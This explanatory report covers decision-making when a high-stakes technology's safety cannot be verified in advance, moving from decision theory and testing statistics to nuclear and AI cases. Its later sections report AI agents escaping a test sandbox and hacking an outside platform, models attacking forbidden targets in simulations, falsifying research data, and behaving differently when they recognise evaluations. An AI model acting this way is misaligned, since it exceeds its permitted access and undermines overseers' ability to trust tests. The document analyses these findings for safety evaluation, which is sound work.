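# Acting when the safety of a high-stakes technology cannot be verified in advance

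## The decision and the kind of uncertainty it involves

Decision theory, economics and engineering all address the problem of whether to use, delay or give up a new technology before anyone can show that it is safe, when a wrong choice might do irreparable damage. The physicists who set off the first nuclear explosion in 1945 faced this kind of decision. A biologist who wanted to release a gene drive (a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population) would face one too, and the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable AI models of their time, face one now.

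In this report, verification in advance means showing, before anyone uses a technology at full scale, that its chance of catastrophe is below a stated level, which is never zero. A catastrophe is a loss so large that later gains could not make up for it. An act is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take far more resources than the act itself did.

Engineers usually learn what is safe by letting small things fail and fixing them, but that method doesn't work here. A new technology has no record, so there are no past failures to count. The possible loss is so extreme that even a small chance of it matters, and because it is irreversible, the first serious failure comes too late for anyone to learn from it. There is often a deadline as well, such as a launch window that will close or an epidemic that keeps growing while the tests run. If a competitor will go ahead regardless,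 holding back may only change who takes the risk.

Doing nothing has its own risks, so it has to be compared with the other options. While a vaccine is held back for testing, people continue to catch the disease, and a society that gives up a technology keeps whatever dangers the technology would have removed.

### The release example

In a small numerical example, a developer has a technology that is either safe or dangerous and can release it now, wait a year and test it, or abandon it. The payoffs are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

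| Option | If the technology is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +100 | −1,000 |
| Wait and test | +90 | −500 on average |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 |

Waiting costs 10 when the technology is safe, because the benefits arrive a year late. When it is dangerous, the test catches the danger half the time, and the developer then abandons the project and gets 0. The other half of the time the test misses it, the developer releases, and the loss is the full 1,000. Hence the average of −500. (A safe technology always passes in this example, which is generous to the test.)

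The standard way to compare such options is by expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is dangerous. Then:

- Release now: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*
- Wait and test: 90(1 − *p*) − 500*p* = 90 − 590*p*
- Abandon: 0

Releasing beats waiting when 100 − 1,100*p* is greater than 90 − 590*p*, which happens when *p* is below 10/510, or about 2%. Waiting beats abandoning when 90 − 590*p* is above zero, which happens when *p* is below 90/590, or about 15%. So the developer should release if *p* is below about 2%, wait if it is between about 2% and 15%, and abandon if it is above about 15%.

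| *p* | Release now | Wait and test | Abandon | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9 | 89.4 | 0 | Release |
| 1% | 89 | 84.1 | 0 | Release |
| 5% | 45 | 60.5 | 0 | Wait |
| 10% | −10 | 31 | 0 | Wait |
| 20% | −120 | −28 | 0 | Abandon |

In the row for 5%, releasing still looks good, with an expected value of 45. A developer who compared it only with abandoning would release at any *p* below about 9%. Releasing is the wrong choice at 5% because the third option has a higher expected value.

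The result also depends on the zeros in the row for abandoning, which treat a world without the technology as neutral. Suppose instead that abandoning it is worth −50, say because a disease goes on killing people. The developer then also loses 50 when the test catches a danger and she abandons the technology, so waiting with a dangerous technology is worth −525 on average. Even so, waiting is better than abandoning until *p* reaches about 23%, so at 20% the developer should test the technology after all.

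### Where the probability comes from

This arithmetic takes *p* as given. For an untried technology, it is not obvious what *p* is or whether such a number exists.

One answer is that a probability is a degree of belief. Roughly, a person's *p* is the price at which she would think it fair to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the technology turns out to be dangerous. The philosopher Frank Ramsey developed a view like this in *Truth and Probability*. The statistician Leonard Savage later showed that anyone whose choices meet a short list of consistency conditions chooses as if she had a single probability for every event and maximized expected value, with outcomes measured by how much she cares about them. On this view the developer always has a *p*, even for something that has never happened. But the theorem requires only consistency. Two developers could both be consistent, one with a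 *p* of 0.1% and the other with a *p* of 20%, and the theorem would not show which of them was closer to the truth.

Ramsey was arguing with John Maynard Keynes, who held in 1921 that some probabilities, and the degrees of belief that go with them, have no numerical value. If Keynes was right, the developer's *p* may not exist.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished three sources of probability. The first is calculation, as when one works out the chances for a fair die from the way it is made. The second is counting, as with fires in buildings, where an insurer who covers enough buildings can treat the losses as a regular cost of business. The third is judgment, as when a manufacturer estimates whether enlarging his factory is worthwhile, but his situation is so particular that there are too few similar cases for him to learn how often such estimates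 are wrong. Knight called uncertainty "risk" when people can measure it, by calculation or counting, and used "uncertainty" for the rest. In current terms, risk is uncertainty with well-founded probabilities.

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used examples to explain what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. The prospect of a European war and the date a new invention will become obsolete are uncertain. He wrote of such things, "We simply do not know." But people still have to act, he said, so they behave as though they had made a proper calculation.

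If a developer estimates the chance of disaster by counting how often similar cases ended in one, the result depends on which cases the developer judges to be similar. Knight conceded that nothing is absolutely unique, and that one can always form a class by defining similarity loosely enough. A frontier AI model is a piece of software, a new industrial product and a technology with military uses, and the share of past cases that ended in disaster is presumably quite different in each of those classes.

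Knight himself gave a good reason not to make much of any of this. He said that when a person faces a single case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to her conduct. She expresses her opinion as a fraction and acts on it as she would on any other odds. If so, the developer should take her best guess at *p* and use the matching row in the table. But Knight also said that people normally see a decision as one of many, among which good and bad luck can even out, and he made an exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life. A possible catastrophe is a very clear example of that exception. The choice should therefore depend on how large the stakes are and how often similar stakes will recur, as well as on the odds.

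### Ambiguity and Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) sharpened the question of whether it matters how well-founded a probability is by describing some bets. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. One has exactly 50 of each color, and you aren't told the mix in the other. You name a color, choose an urn and draw a ball. You get $100 if the ball is the color you named and nothing if it isn't.

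Most people prefer the urn with the known 50–50 mix, whether they are betting on red or on black. If their preference when betting on red reflects a probability, they must think the unknown urn has fewer than 50 red balls. By the same reasoning, they must think it has fewer than 50 black ones. But it has 100 balls, all red or black, so no probability fits both choices.

A second set of bets uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

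| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly choose A over B and then D over C. But C and D are just A and B with $100 added if the ball is yellow. Adding the same amount to both options should not reverse anyone's preference, and one of Savage's conditions rules out this reversal. A and D both have known chances of winning, one in three for A and two in three for D. The chance for B could be anything from zero to two in three, and for C anything from one in three to certainty.

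Ambiguity is the state in which a person knows something about the chances but has little confidence in any one set of numbers. When Ellsberg tried the bets on leading decision theorists, several, including Savage, kept to their choices after seeing the conflict, so the choices are hard to dismiss as confusion. Ellsberg thought that such people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they do not actually expect the worst.

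This attitude can change the decision in the release example. Two developers might both put *p* at 1%, one based on thousands of relevant trials and the other on a hunch. Both would release if they maximized expected value using that figure. But if the second developer raises her figure to 3% because she doesn't trust it, waiting has the higher expected value, at 72 against 67.

She is not necessarily being irrational. In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, Farber (2022) allows that aversion to ambiguity may be a mistake in a laboratory, where the subjects know what the urn could contain, but he finds it much more reasonable elsewhere. If two models of a situation give completely different answers, this suggests that nobody understands the situation, and the truth might match neither model, as if the urn also held green balls that nobody had considered. This seems right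 for an untested technology, where the failure that matters may be one nobody has listed. It is a reason for caution about the second developer's 1%, though it doesn't show how much to add to it.

### Deep uncertainty

Everyone agrees on what the urn bets are and what they pay, but real decisions about technology often lack even that agreement. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 study by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes for the research organization RAND, defines the term "deep uncertainty", which they took from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow about climate policy. By their definition, uncertainty is deep when analysts don't know, or the people deciding cannot agree on, which model describes how the system works, what probabilities to put into it, or how good or bad each outcome would be.

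Each of these can change the decision in the release example. The model assumes that the test catches half of all dangers. If it catches none, waiting is never better than releasing, whatever *p* is, because the developer gives up a year of benefits and learns nothing. As for the values, a loss of 1,000 is rather mild for a catastrophe, since the benefits of ten successful releases would add up to the same amount. For someone who puts the loss at 10,000, the thresholds drop from 2% and 15% to about 0.2% and 1.8%, so a *p* of 2% changes from a borderline case for release to a reason to abandon.

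Because the definition includes the words "cannot agree," a group can be deeply uncertain even when every member has a precise *p* and feels sure of it. The RAND study notes that standard decision analysis may then end in gridlock, because it cannot start until the participants accept a common set of assumptions. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* describes planning methods that do not require such agreement in advance.

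Catastrophes are especially likely to leave people in this position. Farber points out that the worst possibilities tend to be either unprecedented, like runaway AI, or extremely rare, like a global pandemic from a novel virus. Experts can estimate the chances, but they lack the record of past cases that an insurer has. According to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the think tank AI Impacts found an average estimate of 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a far smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting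 contests). The closeness of those two medians is mildly reassuring, but a median can hide a wide spread of opinion, and there are no past extinctions by AI to check the 5% against.

Suppose the experts on the developer's technology put *p* anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, and the evidence does not rule out any figure in between. The developer should release at the bottom of that range, wait in the middle, and abandon at the top, so expected value alone does not settle the choice. Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't obviously help, either. The ordinary average of the two extremes is about 10%, at which she should wait. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product), another respectable way to combine estimates that differ by a large factor, is about 1.4%, at which she should release. Her choice of averaging formula would then determine whether she risks a catastrophe. Other rules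 use the whole set of probabilities at once, but they can also disagree with one another.

Some disagreements among experts do not affect the decision. If their estimates ranged from 3% to 12%, for example, the developer should wait whichever estimate was right. The developer needs to know only whether the true figure is below 2%, between 2% and 15%, or above 15%.

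## Why testing cannot establish safety against rare or new failures

Testing is the obvious way to find out which of those ranges contains the true figure. A test's sensitivity is the probability that a dangerous system fails it. The release example assumed a sensitivity of one half, but it can be far lower for the failures that matter most here.

### Rare failures

Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials without failing, and each trial has the same unknown chance *q* of failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. By a common convention, statisticians reject any value of *q* that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

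(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three: *n* trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. After 300 clean trials, the system might still fail 1% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million clean trials.

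The same formula gives the test length needed for a given sensitivity. Suppose a dangerous version of the developer's technology causes a catastrophe once in a million uses, and a safe version never does. A test of 10,000 uses would expose the dangerous version only about 1% of the time. To reach the sensitivity of one half in the release example, the developer would need about 700,000 uses.

Civil aviation has a much stricter target. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one airplane flying continuously. A fleet of 100 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years logs only about 10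 million hours. Even if none of them ever failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 300 times the target, so the fleet's entire service life would be too short to show that it met the requirement.

That requirement left out software faults. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated what it would take to test software to a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They treated the software as a black box that receives a stream of inputs and has a small, constant chance of failing on each one. The table gives the average time to a single failure.

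| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Engineers can make software more reliable by fixing each bug as they find it, but the bugs that remain are rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli projected this improvement forward using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

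However, testing can establish very low failure rates for a simple system that operates rarely. If a system receives only one input a day in service, and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, they can meet the same target in about 16 months. This doesn't help much with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second.

Self-driving cars went into service even though proving their safety through test driving first looked impractical. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock started from the American rate of about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death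 rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

The robotaxi company Waymo eventually gathered evidence by carrying paying passengers. It reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places. That was less than half of the 275 million miles, but serious injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up sooner. This does not refute Kalra and Paddock. Waymo could gather evidence in service because a car crash harms a few people and investigators can study it afterwards. Nobody can gather evidence this way about a catastrophic failure.

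The rule of three also helps in reading reports about AI, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests of that model. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had the new model continue them in a simulation, and used an automated monitor to rate any misbehavior from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 34 tasks at level 3, which covers acts such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged none at level 4, which covers acts that seem to be part of a broader plan against the developers' intentions.

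Finding no level-4 acts in 54,218 simulated tasks is a good result, but it is compatible with a rate as high as about one in 18,000. At that rate, a model given a million such tasks a day would commit about 55 level-4 acts daily. This bound also assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that the simulated tasks resemble later use.

### Conditions the tests leave out

That last assumption is often false. The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew in 1996, with guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed much faster, and one number grew too large for the space the programmers had allotted to it. The guidance system shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after liftoff. The inquiry board found that nobody had tested the system with Ariane 5's trajectory. More successful flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem.

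Sometimes a test cannot reproduce the scale of real use. A biologist can put a gene drive into caged mosquitoes and see whether it spreads from one generation to the next. But the cage contains none of the species the mosquitoes would meet outside, and it is too small to test how the drive would spread across a continent. A field trial would be more realistic, but if the drive is designed to spread without limit, a realistic trial may be hard to distinguish from a release.

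Tests of AI models have similar gaps, partly because the models increasingly work alongside one another. CNA reported in *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* that in July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Afterwards OpenAI began to measure how separate agents find and influence each other. In one test, an agent with an ordinary browsing task came across a message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, followed them in 52% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI acknowledges that none of its measurements cover messages between agents working for the same user in the same software, although its staff had already noticed such messages.

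Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a result can depend on the setting. OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking puzzles and planted an easier but forbidden target nearby. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a serious attack on the forbidden target 55% of the time, and Astra never did. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported a 0% rate for Astra on a test of this kind. That percentage is hard to interpret without the number of trials, since zero failures in 50 trials allows a failure rate of up to 6%, and zero in 50,000 allows only up to 0.006%. OpenAI is more careful in the system card, where it warns that the test involved only two planted services in unusual puzzles and does not show that the model would respect every limit in the real world.

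The UK's AI Security Institute then ran a test that also used hard simulated puzzles, but in which the model appeared to have internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500. The attacks were simulated, so nobody was harmed. The failure rate in the earlier, fairly similar test had been zero.

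The version of the system can also change between testing and release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant of a later OpenAI model, tested without the separate filters that normally screen biology requests, rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of them. Variants with full safeguards had refused them throughout. Outside testing succeeded here, but the updated versions arrived on November 6, eleven days before the public release, and results from before such a change may not apply to the version the public receives.

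### Failures that happen only once

Some failures would rule out a second trial, however much money or time was available. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this a central argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can observe and correct failures while AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, but that at some point a system will be strong enough for its failure to kill everyone. In their view, the methods for controlling that system will have been tested only on weaker ones, and will have to work the first time under the new conditions. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they can't reach it to make repairs after launch, and they still lose probes.

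A single successful trial rules out only failure rates above 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Humanity's survival so far cannot count as a long series of passed tests either, because anyone alive to check will find that no technology has killed everyone, however large the risk was.

The main reply is that failures in weaker systems give researchers usable warning. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued this three years before the book, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that the critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that researchers can learn a good deal before it by studying how weaker systems fail and finding out by trial and error which remedies work. The disagreement is therefore about how much of what they learn will apply to stronger systems.

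The Hugging Face incident is some evidence for Christiano's side. It was a serious failure, but everyone survived and OpenAI responded. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI cut off frontier training from the live internet, extended its monitoring and demanded stronger evidence of good behavior before release. OpenAI also built the test with the forbidden target, which Astra passed without any training designed for it. This is how learning from a warning should work. Yet Astra's 60 attacks in the British simulation suggest that the lesson carried over only partly, even to a similar situation.

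Yudkowsky and Soares also have an answer that the incident does not rebut. A warning helps with problems that first appear in a weak form. If a system would misbehave only when it had a real chance of getting away with it, experiments on systems without that chance would find no misbehavior. The argument that weaker systems give warning is strong for failures such as carelessness and cheating, which developers already see, but much weaker for this one. The number of passed tests does not show how likely this kind of failure is.

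### Systems that recognize the test

Even a system with limited capabilities can behave differently when tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and run their full pollution controls only during it. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

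Engineers had to write that software on purpose, but an AI model can work out from the context that it is probably in a test without being programmed to. Evaluators count how often the model writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test. This count misses cases where the model recognizes a test but does not write that down.

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in 58% of Apollo's scenarios, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1, according to FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge*. Apollo found no flagrant misbehavior in the later Claude Opus 4.6. However, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not expect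 to learn much without substantial further experiments.

In a podcast episode, 80,000 Hours (2026), a career advice organization, made the stronger-sounding claim that testers had told OpenAI they "couldn't tell whether Astra was safe" and that OpenAI released it anyway. The primary source is Apollo's contribution to the OpenAI system card of September 3, 2026. It concerns GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

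Apollo drew a narrower conclusion, that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra in either direction. In one of Apollo's six simulated environments, a research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo discounted this low rate because it had three days to test a near-final version and because Astra stated that it was under evaluation in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the maximum. For GPT-5.5, an older model, the figure at the high setting was 28%.

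Transformer (2026), a news site about AI, quoted this conclusion but gave only one reason for it, that the model recognized the tests. It left out the limited time, which matters a little because more time would have been easy to provide. Apollo was also judging only its own tests, not everything OpenAI knew about the model, so "couldn't tell" is a fair summary of what Apollo learned but doesn't mean that nobody had any evidence.

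OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks gives some idea of how far models' recognition of tests distorts results. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore can't explain the whole improvement, though unstated awareness still might. The simulation was fairly realistic but not perfect. An AI judge asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

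Bad results are also harder to interpret when a model can recognize a test. In the British simulation, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and sometimes correctly identified details that showed they were. If it attacks only targets that it has correctly identified as simulated, its 60 attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. The institute does not excuse the attacks on these grounds, because in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits.

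OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. The blogger Zvi quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### What a passed test is worth

A passed test is still evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives its size. Imagine 1,000 technologies that look just like the developer's, 50 of them dangerous, so that *p* is 5% before the test. With a sensitivity of one half, the test catches 25 of the dangerous ones. The other 25 pass, along with all 950 safe ones. Among the 975 that pass, the share that is dangerous is 25/975, or about 2.6%. In general, if *s* is the sensitivity and safe technologies always pass:

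probability of danger after a pass = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose that half of the dangerous systems the test would have caught recognize the test and behave well. Its sensitivity falls to one quarter, and a pass lowers the probability of danger only from 5% to 3.8%. In the release example, with *p* at 5%, the expected value of waiting for the test falls from 60.5 to 48. Releasing at once is worth 45, so waiting a year for the weaker test gains only 3.

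Apollo's figure of 51% is a share of test runs, not of dangerous systems, so the one quarter should not be taken from it. A dangerous model that recognized half of its runs as tests, and misbehaved in the rest, would soon be detected. Recognition undermines testing most when it happens in exactly those runs that would otherwise have exposed the danger. This is quite plausible, since a scenario that offers a perfect opportunity for misconduct may also look the most contrived.

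A developer who considers 2.6% too high might test again. How much this helps depends on whether the second test can catch what the first missed. The table assumes a *p* of 5% and a first test with a sensitivity of one half. In the middle column, 30% of dangerous technologies have a flaw that no test of this type can detect, and the tests have independent chances of catching the other dangerous technologies.

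| Tests passed | Every test has a fresh chance | 30% of dangers are undetectable | Every test misses the same dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

After ten passes, the estimates in the outer columns differ by a factor of about 500, although the test results are the same. The developer therefore can't tell from those results alone which column applies.

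Experience with software suggests that shared blind spots are common. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, presumably because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. Ariane 5's backup guidance unit ran the same software as the main unit and failed in the same way.

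Checking whether versions of a program fail independently is also difficult because joint failures are rare. Butler and Finelli consider a system with three versions, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours, where the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If the versions were independent, the system would fail about three times in 100 million hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, over 300 times as often. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers could easily conclude that the versions were independent.

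If the technology is safe, another year of testing loses the developer another 10. After one pass, when the probability of danger is 2.6%, a second year is worthwhile only if the second test would catch at least 38% of the dangers that the first one missed. A test independent of the first would catch half of them. In the middle column of the table, repeating the same kind of test would catch only about 29%, so she should not spend a second year testing unless she can find a test that works differently.

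## When safety rests on an argument instead of a test

Sometimes the only realistic test is the dangerous act itself. For example, testing whether a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere required setting one off. People then have to rely on a theoretical argument that catastrophe is impossible or extremely unlikely. A good argument can support a much lower probability of catastrophe than any practical number of trials could, because it draws on well-tested laws of nature, but it may contain a mistake.

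### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose experts calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*, that is only the probability if the experts' argument is sound. Anyone deciding what to do also has to allow for a flaw. If X is the catastrophe and the vertical bar means "given that the argument is", then:

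P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe remains unlikely, again at one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The result is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the experts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change, so they would do more good by getting someone to check their work.

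In the release example, a loss of 1,000 is too small for this correction to matter, since one in a million and one in a billion are both far below the 2% threshold. But if the loss is a billion and its probability is one in a billion, releasing is the best option, with an expected value of 99. If the probability is one in a million, the expected value is about −900 for releasing and about −410 for waiting for the test, so the developer should abandon the technology.

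Extra uncertainty could as easily lower a middling probability estimate as raise it. But it can raise an estimate of one in a billion far more than it can lower it, because that estimate is already close to zero.

Error rates in research and medicine suggest how often careful arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of a large medical database in which journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. The analysts estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have strong reasons to be careful. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

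These figures are only loosely relevant to a physics calculation that several groups have checked. They come mostly from medicine, and a rounding error rarely reverses a conclusion. But journals retract only papers whose flaws somebody has noticed. One in a thousand seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a solid-looking argument is flawed, though it isn't a measurement.

A safety argument can be flawed in its calculation, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but he didn't account for radioactive heating because nobody had discovered radioactivity yet. A colleague who repeated the calculations could have caught NASA's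 error but not Kelvin's.

The probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument is the hardest number to set. A natural choice is the probability the developer would have used without the argument. Suppose a theoretical argument implies that *p* in the release example is 0.1%, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and she would have estimated 20% without it. Then *p* is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.09%, which is just high enough that she should wait. If she would have estimated 5% without the argument, *p* is 0.59% and she should release.

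This choice is imperfect. Many flaws are harmless, because people often give bad arguments for true conclusions, but a flaw that hid a real danger would leave her worse off than she first thought. For a bizarre physical catastrophe, it is also unclear what anyone would have said without the argument. Still, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes, there is no alternative to rough expert judgments when doing nothing is one of the options.

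She can also work backward. With a loss of a billion, releasing is the best option only if the total probability of catastrophe is below about one in 50 million. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below about one in 50,000. She can then ask whether anyone has good reason to believe it is that low.

Critics worry that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. The reply works for pencils, but it works less well for a new technology if someone has described a specific way it could go wrong.

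Their own argument could also be flawed. They pessimistically assume a 90% chance that people should take the experts' estimate of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The energy released would heat the surrounding air, and the fusion might spread through the entire atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, discussed this with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's work in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed more experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the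 bomb would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the Americans, who had begun the project in a race with Germany, tested the bomb in July 1945.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the theoretical argument in a secret 1946 report, LA-602. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air has to gain energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Hot electrons lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. They did not know the true fusion rate, so the three men exaggerated it. They estimated it from the size of the nuclei, as if nearly every collision that brought two nuclei together led to a reaction, and they credited each reaction with the largest plausible amount of energy. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

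They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", and it shrank as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. A real explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, where fusion is far slower. Even if an enormous bomb heated a large enough volume of air, the X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy. The abstract, which Inside Science quotes in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, calls this "a further safety factor".

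A safety factor of 1.6 means that fusion would have to release energy 1.6 times as fast as in the exaggerated calculation before the reaction could keep itself going. The factor is not a probability, and it protects against errors in the quantities the physicists included but not against a process they left out. They knew this, and at the end of the report they mentioned a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. They called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

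They had left out one reaction. Neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon, and by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled its share in the atmosphere. The reaction had nothing to do with ignition, but its omission shows that a careful analysis of what a bomb does to nitrogen can miss something.

LA-602 ruled out dangerous temperatures only for bombs not much bigger than those then being considered, and by the early 1950s physicists expected hydrogen bombs up to a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bomb. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates, without telling the experimenters why. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at another weapons laboratory, calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could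 sustain a fusion reaction under any circumstances. The argument was right by a wide margin, but the people who relied on it in 1945 had much weaker grounds for believing it.

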